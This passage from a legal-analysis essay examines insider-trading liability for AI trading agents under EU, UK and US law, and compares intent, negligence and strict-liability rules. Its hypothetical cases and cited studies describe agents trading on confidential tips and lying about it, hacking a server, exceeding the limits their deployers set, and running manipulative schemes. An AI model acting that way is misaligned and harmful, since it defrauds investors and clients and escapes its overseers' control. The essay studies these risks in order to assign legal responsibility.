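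Under Swedish law, anybody could have asked to see the contract decision, but the CJEU ruled that the information became public only when Hybricon disclosed it in the way MAR requires. Read literally, the ruling would stop investors from trading on anything important about a company until the company announced it. An AI agent that saw a factory burning in a satellite image would have to wait for the company's announcement before trading, although UK guidance treats a fire that a passenger can see from a train as public.

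Hansen, Lidman and Zackrisson (2026), in *Comment on C-229-24, Brännelius*, doubt that the CJEU meant to create such a broad rule. They propose asking whether other traders are likely to have accessed the information already. CLS Blue Sky Blog also favours a narrow reading. Even on a narrow reading, an agent that requested thousands of official documents and sold shares seconds after receiving an important one might be trading on inside information, although anyone else could have made the same request.

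Another Swedish case shows how little a message needs to say to count as inside information. The country's regulator tried to fine Carnegie, a bank that held shares in Starbreeze as collateral. The case concerned an email saying that someone was on an insider list, the record of people with access to a company's inside information. In *Finansinspektionen v Carnegie Investment Bank AB* (2026), the CJEU considered whether such a message could be inside information if it didn't say why the person was on the list. Lewis Silkin's *CJEU confirms insider list notifications can constitute inside information* (2026) reports that it could, even if the message later proved wrong, as long as it was credible at the time.

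This matters for banks that use a restricted list to block their agents' orders. An agent that can read the list might infer from a newly added company name that a deal is coming. The bank should therefore keep the list in the separate program that checks the orders.

### EU rules for trading systems and AI products

Article 17 of MiFID II, the EU's main directive on investment services, requires investment firms that use algorithmic trading to have systems and controls to ensure that their trading software "cannot be used for any purpose that is contrary to" MAR. Like the US duty to have reasonable policies, this duty doesn't depend on anyone's intent. It doesn't apply to the owner in the retail case, who is not an investment firm.

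Azzutti (2026), in *AI Governance after MiFID II*, describes the directive as technologically neutral, so it can apply to new kinds of software. But Poelzig and Dittrich note that lawmakers wrote its rules on algorithms for systems that follow fixed instructions. A firm can test how such a program responds to a price change more easily than it can test an agent against every document the agent might find.

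The EU's AI Act adds little to the regulation of AI trading. Its high-risk category carries duties on risk management, record-keeping and human oversight, but lawmakers deliberately left AI trading out because financial regulation already covered algorithmic trading. Poelzig and Dittrich suggest using those duties as a model when updating the MiFID II rules. A financial regulator could, for example, require a firm to test its agent with simulated inside tips and keep the results.

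The new Product Liability Directive would also give investors little help. It treats software as a product, applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and lets individuals claim compensation without proving that the manufacturer was careless. But it covers death, injury, property damage and the loss of data not used for work, and its preamble excludes purely financial loss. An investor who sold shares too cheaply to the bank's agent therefore has no claim under the directive against the agent's developer. The hacked company in the break-in case has no claim either, because only individuals can claim.

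### The UK's criminal offence and civil ban

The Criminal Justice Act 1993 makes insider dealing a crime with a maximum sentence of ten years. Only an individual can commit it, so prosecutors can't charge a bank. They must prove that the person had inside information, and knew that it was inside information and that it came from an inside source. The offence covers trading, encouraging another person to trade, and disclosing the information improperly. Someone who would have made the same trade without the information has a defence.

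Recklessness is not enough for this offence. A manager who launches an agent despite bad test results might be reckless under US law, but he does not commit it unless he knows about the merger himself. An employee who tells the agent about the merger so that the bank will buy is at greater legal risk. The bank is a legal person, unlike the agent, so a prosecutor could argue that the employee encouraged the bank to trade.

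The civil ban in Article 8 of MAR, which the United Kingdom kept in its version of the regulation, also applies to firms. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK markets regulator, can impose a fine of any size for a breach. After *Spector*, the FCA's predecessor deleted guidance that had treated the trader's reason for dealing as a sign of insider dealing. According to the law firm William Fry, the predecessor had concluded that it did not need evidence of intention.

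Poelzig and Dittrich's reasoning could therefore apply in the United Kingdom too, although UK courts are free to reject it. They also don't have to follow CJEU decisions made after 2020, including *Brännelius*.

### What the FCA has said about agents

In September 2025, the FCA said that it did not plan new rules for AI and would rely on its existing ones. Its *Emerging Technology Horizon Scan 2026* (2026) warns that systems of several agents "may commit insider trading" or manipulate markets without anyone intending it. In the FCA's example, a firm tells an agent to increase its holdings, and the agent starts a Ponzi scheme or inflates a share price with false claims. The document is not regulatory guidance and does not say who would be liable.

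The FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, came closer to that question in his speech *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI* on 24 June 2026. He said that as agents enter wholesale markets, accountability for regulated activities "must remain clear". He also said the FCA was exploring using AI agents to speed up its monitoring of those markets. CMS's *FCA outlines Regulatory Priorities for Wholesale Markets, and announces new initiatives* reports that the FCA received 3,806 reports of suspicious orders and trades in 2025, 82% of them about possible insider dealing.

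Sheldon Mills's independent review for the FCA, published in July 2026, looked at AI in retail finance. Freeths' *FCA's Mills Review* notes that the review raised concerns about how firms, senior managers, technology suppliers and model developers share accountability. According to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* (2026), the Senior Managers Regime will remain unchanged, though the law firm expects the FCA to clarify how the regime applies to autonomous AI. Under this regime, the FCA can penalise a senior manager who failed to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in their part of the firm. The bank's head of trading could therefore be penalised even if they did not know about the merger.

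### The tip case under all three systems

Suppose the employee in the tip case was advising the target company and the shares traded in the country concerned. The table compares an employee who wanted the bank to buy with one who mentioned the merger only to get help with a memo.

| Law | The employee wanted the bank to buy | The employee wanted help with a memo |
|---|---|---|
| US Rule 10b-5 | The employee committed fraud, and the bank is liable if the employee meant it to benefit | No fraud unless somebody else at the bank intended the trade or was reckless |
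| EU MAR | The bank broke the ban unless it rebuts the presumption or proves a defence; the employee's intent may help to justify a fine | The same presumption applies, but a fine requires proof of fault |
| UK criminal offence | The employee is probably guilty; the bank can't be | Probably nobody is guilty |
| UK civil ban | The FCA can probably fine the bank | The FCA has a good case that the bank broke the ban, though the lack of intent could reduce or prevent a fine |

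The bank would struggle to use the Article 9(1) defence in either version. It told the agent never to use inside information, but it also let an employee who knew about the deal send the agent messages. Poelzig and Dittrich would require technical measures to keep such information out, so an instruction alone would probably fail their test. An identical order drafted before the message arrived would help the bank rebut the presumption of use, as it would under *Adler*.

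If the news came instead from the employee's friend at the target, the US government would have to prove that the tip was unlawful. A regulator applying MAR would not have to prove that, but it would still have to show that the bank possessed the information, through the employee or the agent, and that someone at the bank knew or ought to have known that it was inside information.

The penalties also differ. In the United States, the bank could face an insider trading penalty of up to $3.6 million. MAR requires member states to set the maximum fine for firms at no less than €15 million or 15% of annual turnover. A bank with a turnover of €2 billion could therefore be fined up to €300 million for the same trade, although the regulator would have to make the fine proportionate to the breach.

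## Proposals to impose liability without proof of intent

A US court can't hold a bank liable for its trading agent under Rule 10b-5 without proof of scienter, because the Supreme Court based that requirement on the words of section 10(b). Congress could remove the requirement by amending the statute. Scholars and lawmakers have proposed several rules that would make a deployer or developer liable even if nobody intended the trade.

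### An objective standard of care

Ayres and Balkin assume that today's AI programs have no intentions. They see a program as a risky agent that works for people, and they want the law to focus on the people who design, deploy and use it. A court could presume that an actor intends the foreseeable consequences of its conduct, or it could ignore intention and ask whether the people behind the program took reasonable care. For some risks they would consider strict liability, under which a person pays for the harm no matter how careful they were. Their main examples are defamation and copyright infringement.

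Supporters of strict liability also argue that nobody should get a lighter duty by replacing a human with a program. This argument is powerful in the tip case. If a human trader had read the employee's message and knowingly used the client's secret to make money for the bank, the bank would have been liable for her fraud, even if it had forbidden the trade. When an agent makes the trade instead, there is no guilty trader, so the bank escapes liability. A strict rule for agents would make the bank liable in both situations.

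The comparison isn't exact, because a bank is liable for a human trader's conduct only if she did something wrong. If she honestly but mistakenly believed that the companies had announced the merger, she committed no fraud and the bank owes nothing. Under strict liability, the bank would have to pay when its agent made the same mistake.

A deeper objection is that insider trading is a kind of fraud, but an objective standard would impose liability even on a firm that did not intend to deceive anyone. A firm that forgot to restrict access to a folder could face the same penalty, three times the profit, as one that deliberately cheated its client. This is a good argument against heavy penalties for carelessness, but a much weaker one against making the firm give up its profit.

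### What carries over from market manipulation

Most earlier scholarship on trading algorithms concerns manipulation. Yesha Yadav's 2016 article *The Failure of Liability in Modern Markets* argues that all three usual standards of liability work badly when algorithms trade at high speed:

- **Intent** is hard to prove because traders program their algorithms in advance and may not foresee how they will respond to events.
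- **Negligence** is hard to judge because small errors are common even at careful firms.
- **Strict liability** makes firms pay for harm they couldn't predict. Because markets are connected, one firm's error can cause losses far greater than the firm could ever pay, so firms may trade too little or ignore a liability they could never meet.

Yadav's point about intent applies even more strongly to insider trading by AI agents, since they are less predictable than fixed algorithms. The point about negligence applies less well. Nobody knows exactly how a careful firm avoids contributing to a market crash, but banks have kept deal files away from traders for decades, and a court can ask whether a bank also kept them away from its agent.

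The objection to strict liability is even weaker. Damages for a crash depend on what everyone else lost, whereas US penalties for insider trading depend mainly on the profit from the trade. In the tip case, the bank would owe the SEC at most $4.8 million before interest, including its $1.2 million profit. That amount is unlikely to ruin a bank or drive it out of the market.

Gina-Gail Fletcher argues in the 2021 article *Deterring Algorithmic Manipulation* that deterrence depends on the certainty of punishment. An algorithm can't legally form scienter, and the intent of the person behind it is nearly impossible to establish except in flagrant cases, so punishment becomes too uncertain to deter. Fletcher would therefore focus more on the harm the trading causes.

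The argument about certainty also applies to insider trading, but a test based on harm suits it poorly. Manipulation distorts prices, and regulators can often see the effect in market data. A purchase based on true but secret news pushes the price towards what the shares are really worth. The people who sold to the bank's agent had already decided to sell, and economists have long disagreed about how much such sellers lose, whereas the trader's gain is much easier to measure.

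*Machine Learning, Market Manipulation, and Collusion on Capital Markets*, a 2021 article by Alessio Azzutti, Wolf-Georg Ringe and H. Siegfried Stiehl, deals with systems that learn their own strategies. Such a system could learn by trial and error that manipulating prices is profitable, or that it earns more by not competing with other algorithms. Azzutti, Ringe and Stiehl share Bathaee's worry that legal tests of intent and causation could fail when a system is opaque.

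An agent that learns from its profits could discover that trades based on a particular folder do well, even if nothing indicates that the folder is confidential. The worry about collusion doesn't apply to insider trading, since a single agent can do it without others. Opacity is also less of an obstacle to proving causation than in manipulation cases. An investigator can remove a merger memo and rerun the agent to see whether it still makes the trade, while a manipulative strategy may have no single element to remove.

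### The FAIRR Act's clause on AI models

U.S. Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and John Kennedy, a Republican, proposed a much broader rule in the *Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction Act* (2023), or FAIRR Act. Section 7 would treat anyone who "deploys or causes to be deployed" an AI model as meeting the "scienter, other state of mind, or negligence requirements" of the federal securities laws for anything the model did. They would be liable as if they had done it themselves, unless they "took reasonable steps" to prevent it.

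In the tip case, this clause would have satisfied the scienter requirement for the bank. Awareness of inside information is arguably a "state of mind" too, so the SEC might not have needed to show that any employee's knowledge counted as the bank's. The SEC would still have had to prove that the information was material and nonpublic and that the trade broke a duty.

The clause would also have helped the SEC in the break-in case. If the agent logged in with a stolen password, the law would treat the deployer as having deceived the server's operator by logging in falsely. If the agent got in through a software flaw, there might still be no deception.

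The defence could include written policies "reasonably designed" to prevent violations, the phrase that section 15(g) uses for brokers. The bill did not specify who had to prove that the steps were reasonable, but courts usually put that burden on the party relying on an exception. If the defence succeeded, the ordinary law would apply, and the SEC could still try to prove that someone at the firm had scienter.

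The clause did not distinguish civil cases from criminal ones, which is a serious defect. Read literally, it would have let prosecutors treat a careless engineer as a wilful criminal. A court would probably have rejected that reading or found that the clause violated due process.

Choudhuri objects that agents regularly exceed the limits their makers set, so the rule would punish people who could not have foreseen what happened and would discourage innovation. The reasonable-steps defence is meant to protect such people, but it would work only if courts judged a firm's precautions by what it knew beforehand and did not treat the trade itself as proof that they were inadequate. Choudhuri prefers a sliding scale based on the system's purpose, its autonomy and how closely people supervise it. At the strict end, a company that used an autonomous AI to prepare share-offering documents would be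 liable without fault if it had no meaningful safeguards. A company with good safeguards would escape that liability, so even the strict end is close to a reasonable-steps defence.

### Whether the cost would fall on the wrong company

Jack Solowey, a policy analyst at the libertarian think tank Cato Institute, makes an economic case against the bill in The Regulatory Review's *AI Providers Should Not Be Liable for Users’ Securities Violations*. Economists generally want liability to fall on the "least cost avoider", the party that can prevent the harm most cheaply. A securities firm has a compliance department and knows what it is using the model for. Even an individual can get legal advice about one planned activity more cheaply than a model's provider can guard against every possible violation.

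Solowey accepts that having one clearly liable party would save the courts effort. But he argues that plaintiffs would then sue the richest company they could find, and AI providers would regularly pay for their users' violations. He quotes the economist Tyler Cowen's prediction that the providers would probably go bankrupt if they were fully liable for everything their models produce.

The bill's wording partly answers this. It applied to people who deploy a model. In the tip and shared-files cases that is the firm, which Solowey regards as better placed to prevent the harm. The phrase "causes to be deployed" might also cover a company that sells the model, but the next subsection refers to a "developer", which suggests that the drafters did not see every developer as a deployer. Under the reasonable-steps defence, a general provider would also have to do less than a bank, because which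 steps are reasonable depends on what a company can control.

The best reply to Solowey's argument is that it assumes users know what they are doing with the tool. Legal advice about a "known and specific activity" is of little use to someone whose agent hacks a server while they are asleep. The developer may be able to prevent this far more cheaply, because it trains the model. Onyame and colleagues' extra honesty training, for example, greatly reduced how often a single agent traded on the tip and lied about it. A bank that rents a model through an online interface usually can't retrain it to that extent. On Solowey's own economic test, the deployer should therefore pay for giving an agent too much access, and the developer should pay for a dangerous tendency it could have trained out.

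The 2023 bill would also have barred developers from using a contract to escape civil liability for design defects or breaches of implied warranties that led to a securities violation. A developer could no longer have supplied a trading agent "as is" and left the bank with the whole loss. The bill did not make clear whether a cap on damages would count as a forbidden waiver.

### The version now before Congress

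The 2023 bill lapsed at the end of that Congress. Warner and Kennedy introduced a new bill on 6 August 2026, which probably drops the liability clause or changes it substantially. The official record of the U.S. Senate's *Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction Act* (2026) lists the parts of the US Code that the new bill cites. The list omits the provisions that the 2023 bill cited in its liability clause and in a separate section on higher penalties for deepfakes. This evidence is indirect, since a similar clause could appear under another citation.

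PolicyRisk's *FAIRR Act*, a summary of the new bill, does not mention deemed scienter either. According to the summary, the bill would require the SEC to write rules within 180 days on how firms test, monitor and limit their AI systems, with human oversight and procedures for escalating problems. It would also bar firms from using AI to get around the securities laws. Like California's ban on blaming the AI, that provision would remove an excuse but not the scienter requirement.

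The new rules would cover listed companies, brokers, dealers and exchanges, among others. The summary does not list retail investors or investment advisers, which manage most hedge funds. The bill will lapse in early January 2027, when the current Congress ends, unless both houses pass it first.

### Making developers pay for unintended actions

Several other proposals followed the Hugging Face attack and concentrate on AI developers. The most ambitious is the SAFE AI Act, whose bipartisan sponsors published an outline on 19 November 2026. The bill would impose civil penalties and let states adopt stronger protections (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report that the discussion draft would also hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. A separate bill with the same short name deals with AI-generated sexual abuse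 images (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026).

This provision fits the break-in case well, because the hacked company is a third party and nobody intended the attack. The company could claim from the developer without proving intent. The provision fits the tip case poorly, because an investor who happened to sell shares to the bank's agent on an exchange would struggle to show that the agent had acted "against" them. The bank's client has a better claim to be a victim, but the developer could reply that the bank chose to let its staff send the agent messages.

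The provision would also leave the securities offence unchanged. The developer might pay for the hacked company's investigation and repairs while the deployer kept the trading profit, because making the developer liable does not establish that the deployer had scienter. Hashim and colleagues note that most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months, so even if Congress passed it early in 2027, they would not apply until the second half of 2028.

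Other drafts change the standard of liability or who can be held liable. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for outsiders harmed by an AI agent to sue its developer. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) describes a draft that would require developers and deployers to take care to prevent foreseeable harm, which is essentially a negligence rule. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators from both parties are calling for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models.

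Porcaro (2026) argues in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* that courts could impose strict liability without a new law. US tort law already makes people pay for harm from abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives, even if they took every precaution. Porcaro argues that advanced AI similarly creates some risk to digital infrastructure that nobody can fully remove. The doctrine would suit an AI that breaks into other companies' computers, but courts have mostly applied it to physical harm, which an agent doesn't cause by reading an unlocked memo and buying shares.

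### Legislation or case-by-case enforcement

Hall argues that Congress should act. According to Davis Polk, the first article in his five-part series looks for lessons in the history of crypto regulation. The series covers how AI agents strain the rules on scienter, manipulation and disclosure, and the basic categories of regulated actors. Those categories matter because Congress wrote separate duties for brokers, dealers and advisers, and a company that supplies agents to retail investors may not clearly fit any of them.

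The crypto precedent gives his argument some support. For years, the SEC decided which digital tokens were securities mainly by suing the companies that sold them. In July 2023, two judges in the same New York courthouse disagreed about whether it mattered that investors had bought tokens on an exchange rather than directly from the issuer. A firm deploying a trading agent could face similar uncertainty over whose awareness counts. Courts also have to work within the existing statute, so even a long series of cases might never produce a negligence rule under section 10(b).

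But crypto also shows the risk of waiting for Congress, which did not pass its first major crypto law until July 2025, more than 16 years after bitcoin appeared. However, a statute written before the first real case may address the wrong problem. The White House prefers to rely on lawsuits instead of new rules, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, although experts doubt that US law covers rogue agents. If the law requires proof of intent and nobody had any, more lawsuits will not establish liability.

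### Four rules compared

The table applies four possible rules to the firm that deploys the agent. The intent rule, which also covers recklessness, is current law. Under negligence, the SEC would have to prove that the firm's carelessness led to the trade. Under strict liability, the firm is liable whenever its agent trades on inside information. The last rule is strict liability with an exception for a firm that proves it took reasonable steps.

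In the table's tip case, the employee only wanted help with a memo, and the bank relied on its written instruction. The entries for the three new rules rest on the assumption that trading on stolen information would violate them, though it may not violate current law.

| Rule | Tip case | Shared-files case | Break-in case | Does it reward not looking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Nobody pays unless someone was reckless | Probably nobody pays | Probably nobody pays | Yes, up to the point of recklessness |
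| Negligence | The bank probably pays | The firm probably pays | The deployer pays if it ignored a foreseeable risk | Somewhat, because the SEC needs evidence of carelessness |
| Strict liability | The bank pays | The firm pays | The deployer pays | Yes, if poor records hide the violation |
| Strict liability with a reasonable-steps defence | The bank probably pays | The firm pays unless it proves that its access controls were sound | The deployer pays unless it proves that it restricted and monitored the agent | No, because the firm needs records for its defence |

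Requiring proof of intent discourages firms from testing their AI agents, because a bad result becomes evidence against them. Under a negligence rule, failing to test could itself count as careless. But the SEC would have to reconstruct what the firm did, which is harder if the firm kept few records.

Strict liability removes any argument about what the firm knew, but how well it deters depends on how often firms are caught. Suppose a barrier costing $100,000 a year would cut the chance of a trade like the one in the tip case from 5% to 1%. If the SEC catches every such trade and gets the maximum, the bank pays $4.8 million after making $1.2 million, a net loss of $3.6 million. The barrier then saves an average of $144,000 a year, more than it costs.

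If the SEC catches only one such trade in four, the bank pays an average of $1.2 million for each trade, exactly what it earns. Because the barrier saves nothing, the bank has no financial reason to buy it. The bank also has a reason not to keep detailed logs, because they make it easier for the SEC to prove that the agent used the tip. Fletcher's point about certainty applies here too, since removing the need to prove intent does not help much if nobody discovers the trade.

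A reasonable-steps defence makes the same logs useful to the bank, which will struggle to prove that its controls worked if nobody can tell which files the agent opened. This is the main practical difference from negligence, where missing evidence usually weakens the SEC's case. Poelzig and Dittrich's "compliance by design" defence would create a similar incentive in the EU to keep logs.

The defence has its own weaknesses. Firms might spend money on policies that look good in court but do little to control the agent. A retail investor could do little more than leave the approval step on and keep the agent out of their work email. If a careful bank's agent learned of a client's merger from a meeting title that nobody expected it to see, the bank would have a good defence and would also keep its $1.2 million profit, made at the expense of investors who didn't know about the merger.

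Congress could deal with that last problem by always making the deployer give up what its agent earned from inside information, but making it pay a penalty only if it had failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the trading. Yadav's concern about ruinous liability would then have little force, since a deployer that had taken those steps would only be returning a gain. US courts can already order an innocent person to hand over the proceeds of someone else's securities fraud, but they can't do so when a program made the trades and no person did anything wrong, because there has been no fraud.
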